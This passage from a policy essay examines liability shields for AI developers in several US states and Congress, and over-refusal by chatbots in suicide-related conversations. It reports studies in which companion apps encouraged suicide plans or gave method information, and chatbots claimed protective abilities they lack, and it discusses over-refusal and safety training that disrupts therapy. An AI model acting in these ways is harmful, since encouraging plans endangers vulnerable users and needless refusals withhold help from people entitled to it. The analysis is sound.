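These requirements are weaker than they look, because the supplier writes its own promises and the law doesn't require anyone to approve them. A company that behaves as Cox did should still fail the requirement to follow its policy. But a supplier that promises to have a counselor join a crisis conversation within two minutes loses the defense if the counselor takes three, while one that promises an "appropriate and timely" response will seldom lose it. The comparison with a licensed therapist has the same weakness, because the supplier chooses the test.

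The defense also reaches very few claims. According to the codified text in Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, it applies only to actions alleging a violation of two subsections of Utah's licensing law. The first defines unlawful conduct, such as practicing a profession without a license. The second defines unprofessional conduct. A company accused of practicing therapy without a license could therefore use the defense, but it would be useless against parents suing for negligence, defective design or failure to warn. It doesn't cover the $2,500 fines either. (The bill's own summary says that it creates "rebuttable presumptions", which is wrong.)

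It is hard to tell whether any company has filed a policy, because the law doesn't require the licensing division to publish or count the policies. A public-records request would settle the question. There are reasons to expect few filings, since the defense is narrow and a policy has to state the chatbot's intended purposes, which could cause trouble with the FDA. A company that calls its product a wellness app might not want to file a document about treating depression.

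### California's SB 813

SB 813 began as a much broader shield. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) traces the idea to the nonprofit Fathom and to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who became a fellow there. A company could volunteer to have outside experts check whether it took more care than the industry norm over some risk, such as children's safety. If they certified the company, it would get some protection from lawsuits. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill, and Fathom sponsored it.

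In the first version, California's attorney general would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each would follow its own plan, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not modify. If a certified system injured somebody, the certification would be an affirmative defense to any claim that didn't allege intentional misconduct.

This was close to the verified shield in the worked example, which makes people safer only if the audits are reliable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, gave several reasons to doubt that they would be. Certifiers would compete for customers and could attract them by lowering their standards, which is how TRUSTe's lenient seal outsold a stricter one. They would also audit their own independence from the industry. The harshest penalty in the bill for certifying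 a dangerous product was the loss of their designation. Fathom expected only a handful of organizations, including itself, to qualify.

The staff also noticed that the defense protected companies that merely used a certified system. Suppose a firm buys certified software for its self-driving cars, sees serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the firm or the software's developer. The firm would do best not to investigate the problems, because evidence that it knew of the danger might help to prove intent. Similarly, if a certified companion chatbot encouraged someone to commit suicide, the family would lose the right to sue that another California bill was about to create.

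Both consumer groups and businesses opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, pointed out that a company could already tell a jury it had met a good standard. They saw no reason for victims to lose their case when the standard was bad. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected that the bill would protect developers who recklessly cut corners.

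The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill left "heightened care" and "significant harm" undefined and gave the job to an attorney general without technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies such as ISO. Both objected to excluding industry from the certifiers.

Oddly, trade groups opposed a bill that offered their members near-total immunity. They may have expected that every company would end up needing certification. Or, in early 2025, their members may have expected to pay so little in lawsuits that the shield wasn't worth an audit, as in the 20% row of the worked example. The suits over ChatGPT and suicide didn't begin until that August.

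The bill's academic supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could update standards faster. That is a good case for private standard-setting, but not for letting compliance with a standard end an injured person's claim.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10 to 0. Under the new wording, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption was therefore weak, and it did not apply to design-defect claims because it concerned only reasonable care. A developer would have gone through the same certification for much less protection. The bill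 stalled later that year.

The 2026 version of SB 813 created a state commission to write standards for voluntary audits, and had no shield. In July the bill gained a sentence about how courts should treat an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists that sentence among the amendments McNerney accepted in response to feedback. By then the plaintiffs' lawyers and the Children's Advocacy Institute were no longer registered as opponents, and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill. TechNet still opposed it, now because other states were writing similar but incompatible rules. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every use of AI.

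The legislature then dropped the commission too. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law the governor signed on September 9. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are outside bodies competent to assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one. An IVO can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, though an IVO will still want the company's repeat business.

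SB 813 now makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The bill therefore ended up offering the weakest level of protection, roughly what the law already provided.

The sentence is also loosely written. It mentions that an audit took place but not whether the system passed, and it doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. A jury would presumably want to know the result. The injured person's lawyers would want to use a critical audit, so a company with doubts about its chatbot has a reason not to commission one.

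### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, on June 12, 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for their products' errors only when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a license, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment.

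Before releasing the product, the developer must publish two documents. One is a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The other is the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The developer can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

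The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new type of failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its model confuses two drugs, and hasn't updated its documents by May. A patient who gets the wrong drug in May because the doctor didn't know about the problem can sue. Unless the developer was reckless, a patient hurt by an unrelated error can't sue, and neither can one who got the wrong drug in mid-March, before the deadline.

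The immunity doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Otherwise it overrides state law, including liability for ordinary negligence. The bill defines an error partly as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence law would normally hold the developer responsible for such errors.

These conditions require more than a policy and a filing fee. Publishing the model's instructions would let outsiders see whether a developer had instructed the model to keep people talking. But a model card satisfies the bill even if it honestly reports frequent errors. The card also has to be only as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the industry would set its own standard, much as employers did with harassment policies.

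The bill assumes that the professional will catch the errors or pay for them, but sometimes neither will happen. If a doctor reasonably relies on the software and it is wrong, the doctor isn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation.

The bill does not cover teenagers who talk to ChatGPT on their own. It is less clear whether it would apply if a therapist told a client to use a chatbot between sessions. The client would be the user, but the therapist could be said to be using the chatbot to provide treatment. The bill's proposed start date of December 1, 2025 has passed.

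### Mass harm in Illinois

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois on February 4, 2026. The bill concerned "critical harms" from the most powerful models, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. These harms included those from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make.

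The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would shield a developer from liability for such harm if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (BillTrack50, 2026). A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had raised a similar idea in California in August 2025, when its head of global affairs wrote to the governor under the heading *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

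OpenAI backed the bill, saying that its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its lobbyists called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible" because developers would get so much protection in return for so little. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that companies engaged in very dangerous activities are usually liable whatever their state of mind.

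The critics were right about the condition, which is the paperwork shield from the worked example with an exception for recklessness. Munis notes that the bill provided no way to enforce the safety plan. The threshold also had a perverse effect, because a negligent developer could owe damages if its model contributed to 99 deaths but not if it contributed to 100.

A better argument for treating such disasters separately is that no company could pay for the worst of them. But under Shavell's model, that is a reason to impose a mandatory standard, and SB 3444 removed the liability without imposing one.

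On May 22 the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The legislature sent it to the governor on June 26. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers with powerful models and over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

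SB 315 requires much more than SB 3444 did and doesn't offer immunity in return. Its safe harbor only lets a developer meet an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, and the federal standard must include audits at least as rigorous as the state's. SB 315 also gives private individuals no new right to sue.

Neither Illinois bill deals much with the dangers that chatbot users have faced so far. SB 315 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a hundred suicides after separate conversations wouldn't qualify. Anthropic also supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

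### Texas, Virginia, Ohio and Connecticut

The Texas law, HB 149, forbids, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defense if it discovered the violation through feedback, its own testing, or an internal review under a recognized framework such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. This resembles the EPA's Audit Policy, except that the company doesn't have to report itself. The defense may seldom matter for chatbots, because a company that intended its product to encourage suicide would already know that before testing it.

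Virginia's governor vetoed a 2025 bill on AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending. The bill would have created a legal presumption that companies meeting its requirements had taken reasonable care.

Fathom told Axios in 2025 that it wanted to take its certification idea to more states. TechNet's letter on SB 813 cites two measures of this kind, a proposal for IVOs in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot program in Connecticut (SB 5). The Connecticut bill also regulates companion chatbots, and Whiteboard Advisors expected the governor to sign it in the spring (*State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions*, 2026). A pilot would be useful if the state recorded what the certifiers found and whether the certified products then caused fewer injuries. Nobody kept such records for Ohio's cybersecurity defense.

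### The White House and Congress

A federal law could make many state shields irrelevant by displacing the state claims they protect against. In its National AI Framework, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to write a single set of national rules. But it also asked Congress not to preempt state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

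The administration has been less accommodating in practice. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill that combined AI transparency with children's safety. It also spoke with officials in Nebraska and Tennessee about bills in those states, both of which had started out similar to the transparency laws in California and New York. The White House may have objected only to the transparency half of the Utah bill, but a state that combines the two subjects can't be sure the exception for children's safety will apply.

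The effect on chatbot companies depends largely on whether Congress would extend the exception to lawsuits. The Habibs' wrongful-death claims over a 15-year-old rest on general negligence and product liability law, which also protects adults. If Congress preserved only statutes written for children, the Habibs might lose their claims, and the family of an adult almost certainly would.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would use Fathom's certifiers (IVOs) without offering a liability shield. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal center would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. The IVOs would see unredacted records, and the center could refer problems to the attorney general.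 Because the audits would be mandatory, the government wouldn't need to offer developers immunity to get them to cooperate.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

A company can also reduce its liability by persuading legislators to leave it out of a law. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced nationwide in 2026, 16 of which became law. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with the law Oregon passed in March. All six closely resembled Oregon's law but had similar changes that favored industry.

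Five of the six bills, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots that sit inside another service, which could free Meta and Google from the rules for some of their most popular products. The bills also restricted lawsuits under the new rules, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. They narrowed the extra duties toward children as well. In Hawaii the duties would apply only if a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor, and in Arizona they covered only minors who held an account.

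Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google and the sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions about who wrote the exemptions. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that technology lobbyists commonly supply whole bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. The shared wording is good evidence of coordination, though legislators also copy one another without help from lobbyists.

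These provisions aren't conditional shields, because a company doesn't have to do anything to benefit from them. They don't directly limit ordinary negligence claims, but they weaken them, because an exempt company can't violate the statute and a family therefore has no violation to cite as evidence. The rule about knowing a user's age also gives companies a reason not to find out. Bagchi responds that a company can't verify ages without invading privacy. That loss of privacy matters, especially for adults who want to ask a chatbot about their health.

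Idaho and Nebraska had enacted chatbot laws by the spring, according to MultiState. Nebraska's law may have come from a different bill than the one Google supported, since that bill looked likely to die in committee.

### Model bills that reject the bargain

Some advocacy groups want legislatures to state that compliance is not a defense. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, following a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". The bill would also classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would end OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service.

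Under the bill, the injured person would still have to show that the model was defective. Courts would consider much of what a shield might require, including the developer's testing, monitoring and safeguards, but would ask whether these worked. A control that nobody could realistically use wouldn't protect the developer. Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The bill would also void contracts that make an app company cover the model developer's liability, so a developer couldn't pass the risk to a start-up with no money.

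*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) goes much further. Three consumer and children's groups developed the bill, which would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury it caused a user through the chatbot, even if it had taken "all reasonable care". Unlike the Future of Life Institute's bill, that rule doesn't mention a defect. Read literally, it might make a company pay when a user follows a sensible exercise plan from its chatbot and sprains an ankle. Courts would probably limit the rule through their rules on causation, but the wording leaves them to decide how.

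Neither model bill contains a shield, but either would make one more valuable to companies. A company that had to pay for injuries even when it had been careful would give up much more for immunity than one that could avoid liability by taking care, so a legislature could demand more in return.

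## What would over-removal look like in a chatbot?

A company that faces lawsuits over its chatbot's answers can protect itself by making the chatbot say less. The chatbot might refuse to answer a question, recite a hotline number or end the conversation, and the company might block a group of users entirely. Over-refusal means refusing or deflecting a request that the chatbot could have answered safely and usefully.

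The removal inequality applies to chatbots too. A good answer to a woman anxious about her divorce earns the company a few cents, while a bad answer to a suicidal user could lead to a wrongful death suit. The company therefore has a reason to deflect her question even if she is very unlikely to be in danger.

Over-refusal is harder to see than over-removal, though. When a website deletes a user's post, usually after a complaint, the user can notice that it's gone. The answers a chatbot withholds were never written, so researchers have no archive of them. Chatbot users can't send a counter-notice and may not even recognize a refusal. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) preferred blunt refusals because gentler ones hidden in a friendly reply made it "harder to figure out what's going on".

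Unlike deleting a post, refusing a user also doesn't end the company's problem, because the user is still there and may now feel worse. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can leave a distressed person isolated, which it calls "abrupt refusal secondary harm", but it doesn't measure how often this happens. A family could sue whether a chatbot encouraged a suicidal teenager or abandoned him. The *Nally* ruling on pastors suggests that an abandonment claim would be harder to win, so refusing is still the safer choice for the company.

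### What happens after the hotline number

Current chatbots nearly always mention outside help when a user talks about suicide. They differ in what they do next, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026 the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a statement such as "I have thought about killing myself". Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, with lines like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

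In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended help in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped once the user declined, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. For each of the five chatbots with two versions in the study, the newer version stopped sooner.

It isn't obvious how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its referral, and it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Chatbots that dropped the referral early were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which suicide-prevention courses for laypeople discourage.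 Only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that companies may add to their apps. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public apps. The team, mostly from a Singapore government agency, had a language model play six people in distress, including two teenagers and an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit suicide plan in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked each harmful behavior in the replies, such as shaming the user, validating harmful beliefs or encouraging the plan.

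| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors | Average harmful behaviors per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
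| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

The companion apps also did worse on crisis referrals, with 5.4% coverage compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When the user had a plan, 71% of the companion apps' conversations included at least one reply that glorified or normalized suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave information about methods.

The scores depend on a single judge from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.5. Six experts approved the definitions the judge used, but that doesn't validate its individual scores. Favoritism can't explain the whole pattern, since a competitor's model, Claude Sonnet 5, did best. That model belongs to the family that dropped referrals soonest in the other study, so persistence with referrals is a poor measure of safety. For companion apps, the evidence points to too little caution rather than too much.

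### Measuring over-refusal

Those studies concern people who clearly need help. Over-refusal also affects people who ask about suicide for harmless reasons or who are upset but in no danger.

In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, published in late 2025, Anthropic reported that in its own tests Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research and responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests. In longer conversations, where Anthropic also checked whether Claude offered resources "without being overbearing", Opus 4.5 passed in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic didn't separate the failures into too cautious and not cautious enough, so Opus 4.5 could have been overbearing in anywhere from zero to 14% of these scenarios. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

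Outside testers are less satisfied with Claude's judgment. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, credits Claude with providing crisis resources but finds that it can't reliably tell when to give users information, when to listen and when to refer them to help.

A refusal rate also depends on how researchers classify referrals. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) counted a referral as a refusal only if it replaced a real response to the user. They gave eight models 3,247 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five rarely refused. Most of the eight are small models, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading apps.

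When the researchers told Llama what kinds of distress a Reddit post expressed, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its responses with at least one risky feature rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. When they instead gave the models a response protocol developed with clinicians, risk fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals also fell among the models that had refused most. The researchers also adapted the scoring rubric, which may favor models that follow their protocol. But the result suggests that companies can reduce both refusals and risky responses to distressed people.

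Safety training can also interfere with treatment. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 250 scenarios from Prolonged Exposure, a therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a traumatic memory. The models interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, offer false reassurance or insert crisis hotline numbers. In the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. This matters mainly for dedicated therapy products, because a general chatbot is a poor place to attempt such an exercise.

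Users' accounts show why over-refusal is hard to define. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. When one user mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot said that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". A third avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared a visit from the police.

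On average, the people surveyed rated refusals close to the middle of a scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, and they rated the long-term effects better than the immediate ones. Most of the refusals they saw came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, so typical refusals may be less harmful.

Some users have few alternatives to a chatbot. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to one in a mental health crisis, often because they couldn't reach a professional or didn't want to burden anyone. The mental health experts the team interviewed still considered contact with other people essential, so they would want a chatbot to keep encouraging it.

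Professionals don't fully agree on what a good answer is either. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and outside groups, reports that the industry has no shared view of what counts as an appropriate response. Any published rate of over-refusal therefore depends on someone's choice of standard.

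### A detector that is usually wrong

The clinicians' ratings come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

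OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update made ChatGPT's responses about suicide and self-harm fall short of its standards 65% less often. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The new model scored 91% on an automated test, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose these standards and ran the tests itself. It did not report how many people ChatGPT had sent to a hotline unnecessarily, though it acknowledged having to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

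A crisis detector would probably raise many false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 conversations, or 0.15%, involve a crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would catch 1,350 crises and raise 19,970 false alarms, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. For even half of its alarms to be correct, the company would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 2% to less than 0.14%.

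The table compares this standard detector with two others. The sensitive detector catches 99% of crises and wrongly flags 20% of other conversations. The weak one catches 50% and wrongly flags 2.06%. All the rates are invented.

| | Standard | Sensitive | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 1,350 | 1,485 | 750 |
| Crises missed | 150 | 15 | 750 |
| False alarms | 19,970 | 199,700 | 20,569 |
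| Total alarms | 21,320 | 201,185 | 21,319 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 94% | 99% | 96% |

If the law penalizes the company only for missed crises, the company will prefer the sensitive detector. That detector catches 135 more crises than the standard one but raises about 180,000 more false alarms, or about 1,330 for each additional crisis caught.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what an alarm does. When Anthropic's detector flags a conversation on Claude's website, the site shows a banner with sources of help. Most people would probably accept 1,330 unnecessary banners to reach one person in crisis. If each alarm ended the conversation instead, 1,330 people would lose one that might have been helping them. A law that counts only missed crises treats the two responses alike, and the company may prefer to end the conversation because the chatbot then can't write anything worse.

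Companies adjust these thresholds. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its detectors sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was tuning them. It was also considering letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases, and has since introduced a similar feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. A false alarm that reaches a user's mother does much more harm than an unnecessary banner.

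### What California will count

Like the other states' companion chatbot laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to have a crisis protocol that refers suicidal users to help. From July 1, 2027, companies must report every year how many referrals they issued and what protocols they have, and a state office will publish the data.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of how much help people received. If every alarm in the example led to one referral, the companies with the standard and weak detectors would report almost identical totals, although the weak detector missed five times as many crises. The company with the sensitive detector would report nine times as many referrals as either and look far more active, mostly because it had referred people who were fine.

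The total number of referrals also depends on how a company counts them. In Nepal and colleagues' scripted conversations, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave about eleven referrals to a user who kept declining them, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave about one.

Referring someone to a crisis line also doesn't ensure that they get help. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when a number appears out of context. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026), a study of chatbots that claim protective abilities they don't have, warns against using referral frequency to summarize how well a chatbot protects people. In one of its tests, a Gemini model made such claims in every session and referred users to a hotline in 61% of sessions. California would count those referrals but not the false claims.

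An earlier version of the bill would have collected better information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required companies to undergo regular independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Detection counts would have had the same false-alarm problem as referral counts. But a chatbot that often brings up suicide itself is a clear warning sign, and an auditor could have read some of the conversations. The final law requires neither audits nor a count of how often the chatbot brings up suicide. The referral count may still expose a company whose protocol doesn't run at all, since its total would be close to zero.

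### Character.AI's withdrawal from minors

A company can avoid having to detect crises by turning away a whole group of users. In 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. The company apologized to them for removing "a key feature of our platform" but called the decision "the right thing to do" given the questions about how teenagers use the technology, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

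The ban can be read as large-scale over-removal, similar to Craigslist's closure of its personals section. Most teenagers who chat with fictional characters are presumably not in crisis, and they lost the feature along with those who were. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to other apps, possibly worse ones. The ban also ended conversations for teenagers who had come to depend on a character, which could be painful for the users the company was worried about.

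On the other reading, Character.AI withdrew a dangerous product from the people it was most likely to hurt. It faced lawsuits from bereaved families, and Liao and colleagues' results suggest that it hadn't made its characters safe even by mid-2026. Their simulated users included teenagers, so the results also suggest what a real teenager who got past the age check might encounter. On this view, the ban's main weakness is that the company chose it and could reverse it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments.

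The second reading fits the evidence better, because the company doesn't seem to have had a safe version to offer. This reading is weaker if most of the teenagers moved to apps with equally poor safeguards, because then the ban reduced Character.AI's liability more than it reduced harm.

No shield required the ban, so it shows what background liability and bad publicity can do. If a legislature offered a shield to any company that excluded minors, general assistants might exclude them too, and teenagers would lose help with homework as well as conversations about their feelings.

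### Would less liability lead to better answers?

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* (May 2026) argues that lawsuits and new laws will cause over-refusal. It builds on *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece by Miers, a law professor, and Yeh, a law student.

Techdirt expects companies worried about lawsuits to push the 988 crisis line at any sign of distress, cut conversations off or avoid the subject of suicide. Even specialists often can't predict who will die by suicide, so a company can't know which conversations will later lead to a lawsuit. These responses could deepen a user's shame or drive people to places with less oversight. More than a million people a week use general chatbots for emotional support, and nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek professional help. In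 a survey of over 1,000 users of Replika, 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide.

The proposed remedy is a liability shield, modeled on Section 230, for companies that provide mental health support. According to the article, a chatbot company that tries to help distressed users takes on legal risk, as Prodigy did before that law, and could avoid the risk by refusing to talk to them. With a shield, it could invest in detecting distress and handing people over to trained humans.

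The Techdirt article overstates what California's SB 243 does. The law requires a referral when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, not at any hint of distress. People can sue under it only for injuries resulting from a violation, so a company that complies isn't liable under it just because someone later links a conversation to a death. But the law leaves ordinary negligence and product liability claims in place, and these could create the pressure Techdirt describes.

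So far, chatbots haven't changed in the way the article predicts. When Nepal and colleagues ran their test, SB 243 had been in force for months and suits against OpenAI were multiplying. Every chatbot except the three most persistent offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of its replies after the user declined help. The newer versions also pushed outside help less than the older ones. The companion apps that Liao and colleagues tested gave few referrals. Neither study included people who were merely sad, so companies could still be sending too many of them to hotlines.

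Lawsuits didn't stop OpenAI from improving ChatGPT either. It reported the 65% reduction in substandard responses two months after the Raine family sued. The timing counts against the claim that liability stops companies from investing in such improvements. It doesn't show that liability caused this one, because OpenAI had begun working with physicians before the suit, and bad publicity alone might have had the same effect.

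The evidence of benefits is too weak to support the article's argument. The Replika survey relied on users' self-reports, as Techdirt acknowledges, and it couldn't include anyone who had died. In Liao and colleagues' tests, 77% of Replika's conversations contained five or more harmful behaviors. The app has probably changed since the survey, but both results could also be true, because an app can comfort lonely people and still fail badly in a crisis.

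The evidence that weak safeguards cause harm has limits too. Liao and colleagues tested simulated users, who can't be hurt, and no jury has yet decided the allegations in the families' lawsuits. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year, but the timing alone can't show what caused her death.

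Still, OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. A company doesn't have to predict who will die to know that its chatbot shouldn't encourage a user who has described a plan. It is also hard to prove what caused a suicide, which already protects companies.

The comparison with Prodigy is more convincing. A company that builds a detector creates a record of every crisis it noticed, which a family's lawyers can use to show that the company knew of the danger. Liability could therefore discourage companies from looking for crises, since a company that never looks has no such record. Protecting companies that do look might help.

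But Section 230 is a poor model for that protection, because it requires almost nothing of platforms. Techdirt argues that the shield should cover "thoughtful, helpful mental health support" but doesn't explain who would decide which chatbots provide it. If nobody checked, the shield would equally protect a company whose chatbot encouraged a user's plan and one whose chatbot tried to talk the user out of it.

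## Is a shield better than ordinary liability?

Other supporters of shields want the government to license private verifiers to audit AI companies and certify the careful ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this idea. Opponents of shields think ordinary liability, with some reforms, would do more for safety.

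### The case for a bargain

Dean Ball argues that if legislatures do nothing, judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic" would write the first safety standards for AI, in whatever order accidents occurred. Most suits end in settlement or dismissal, so few would give other companies a precedent to follow. Similar injuries can also lead to very different awards. And because lawyers prefer to sue defendants with money, a start-up's mistake may lead to a lawsuit against the large company whose model it used.

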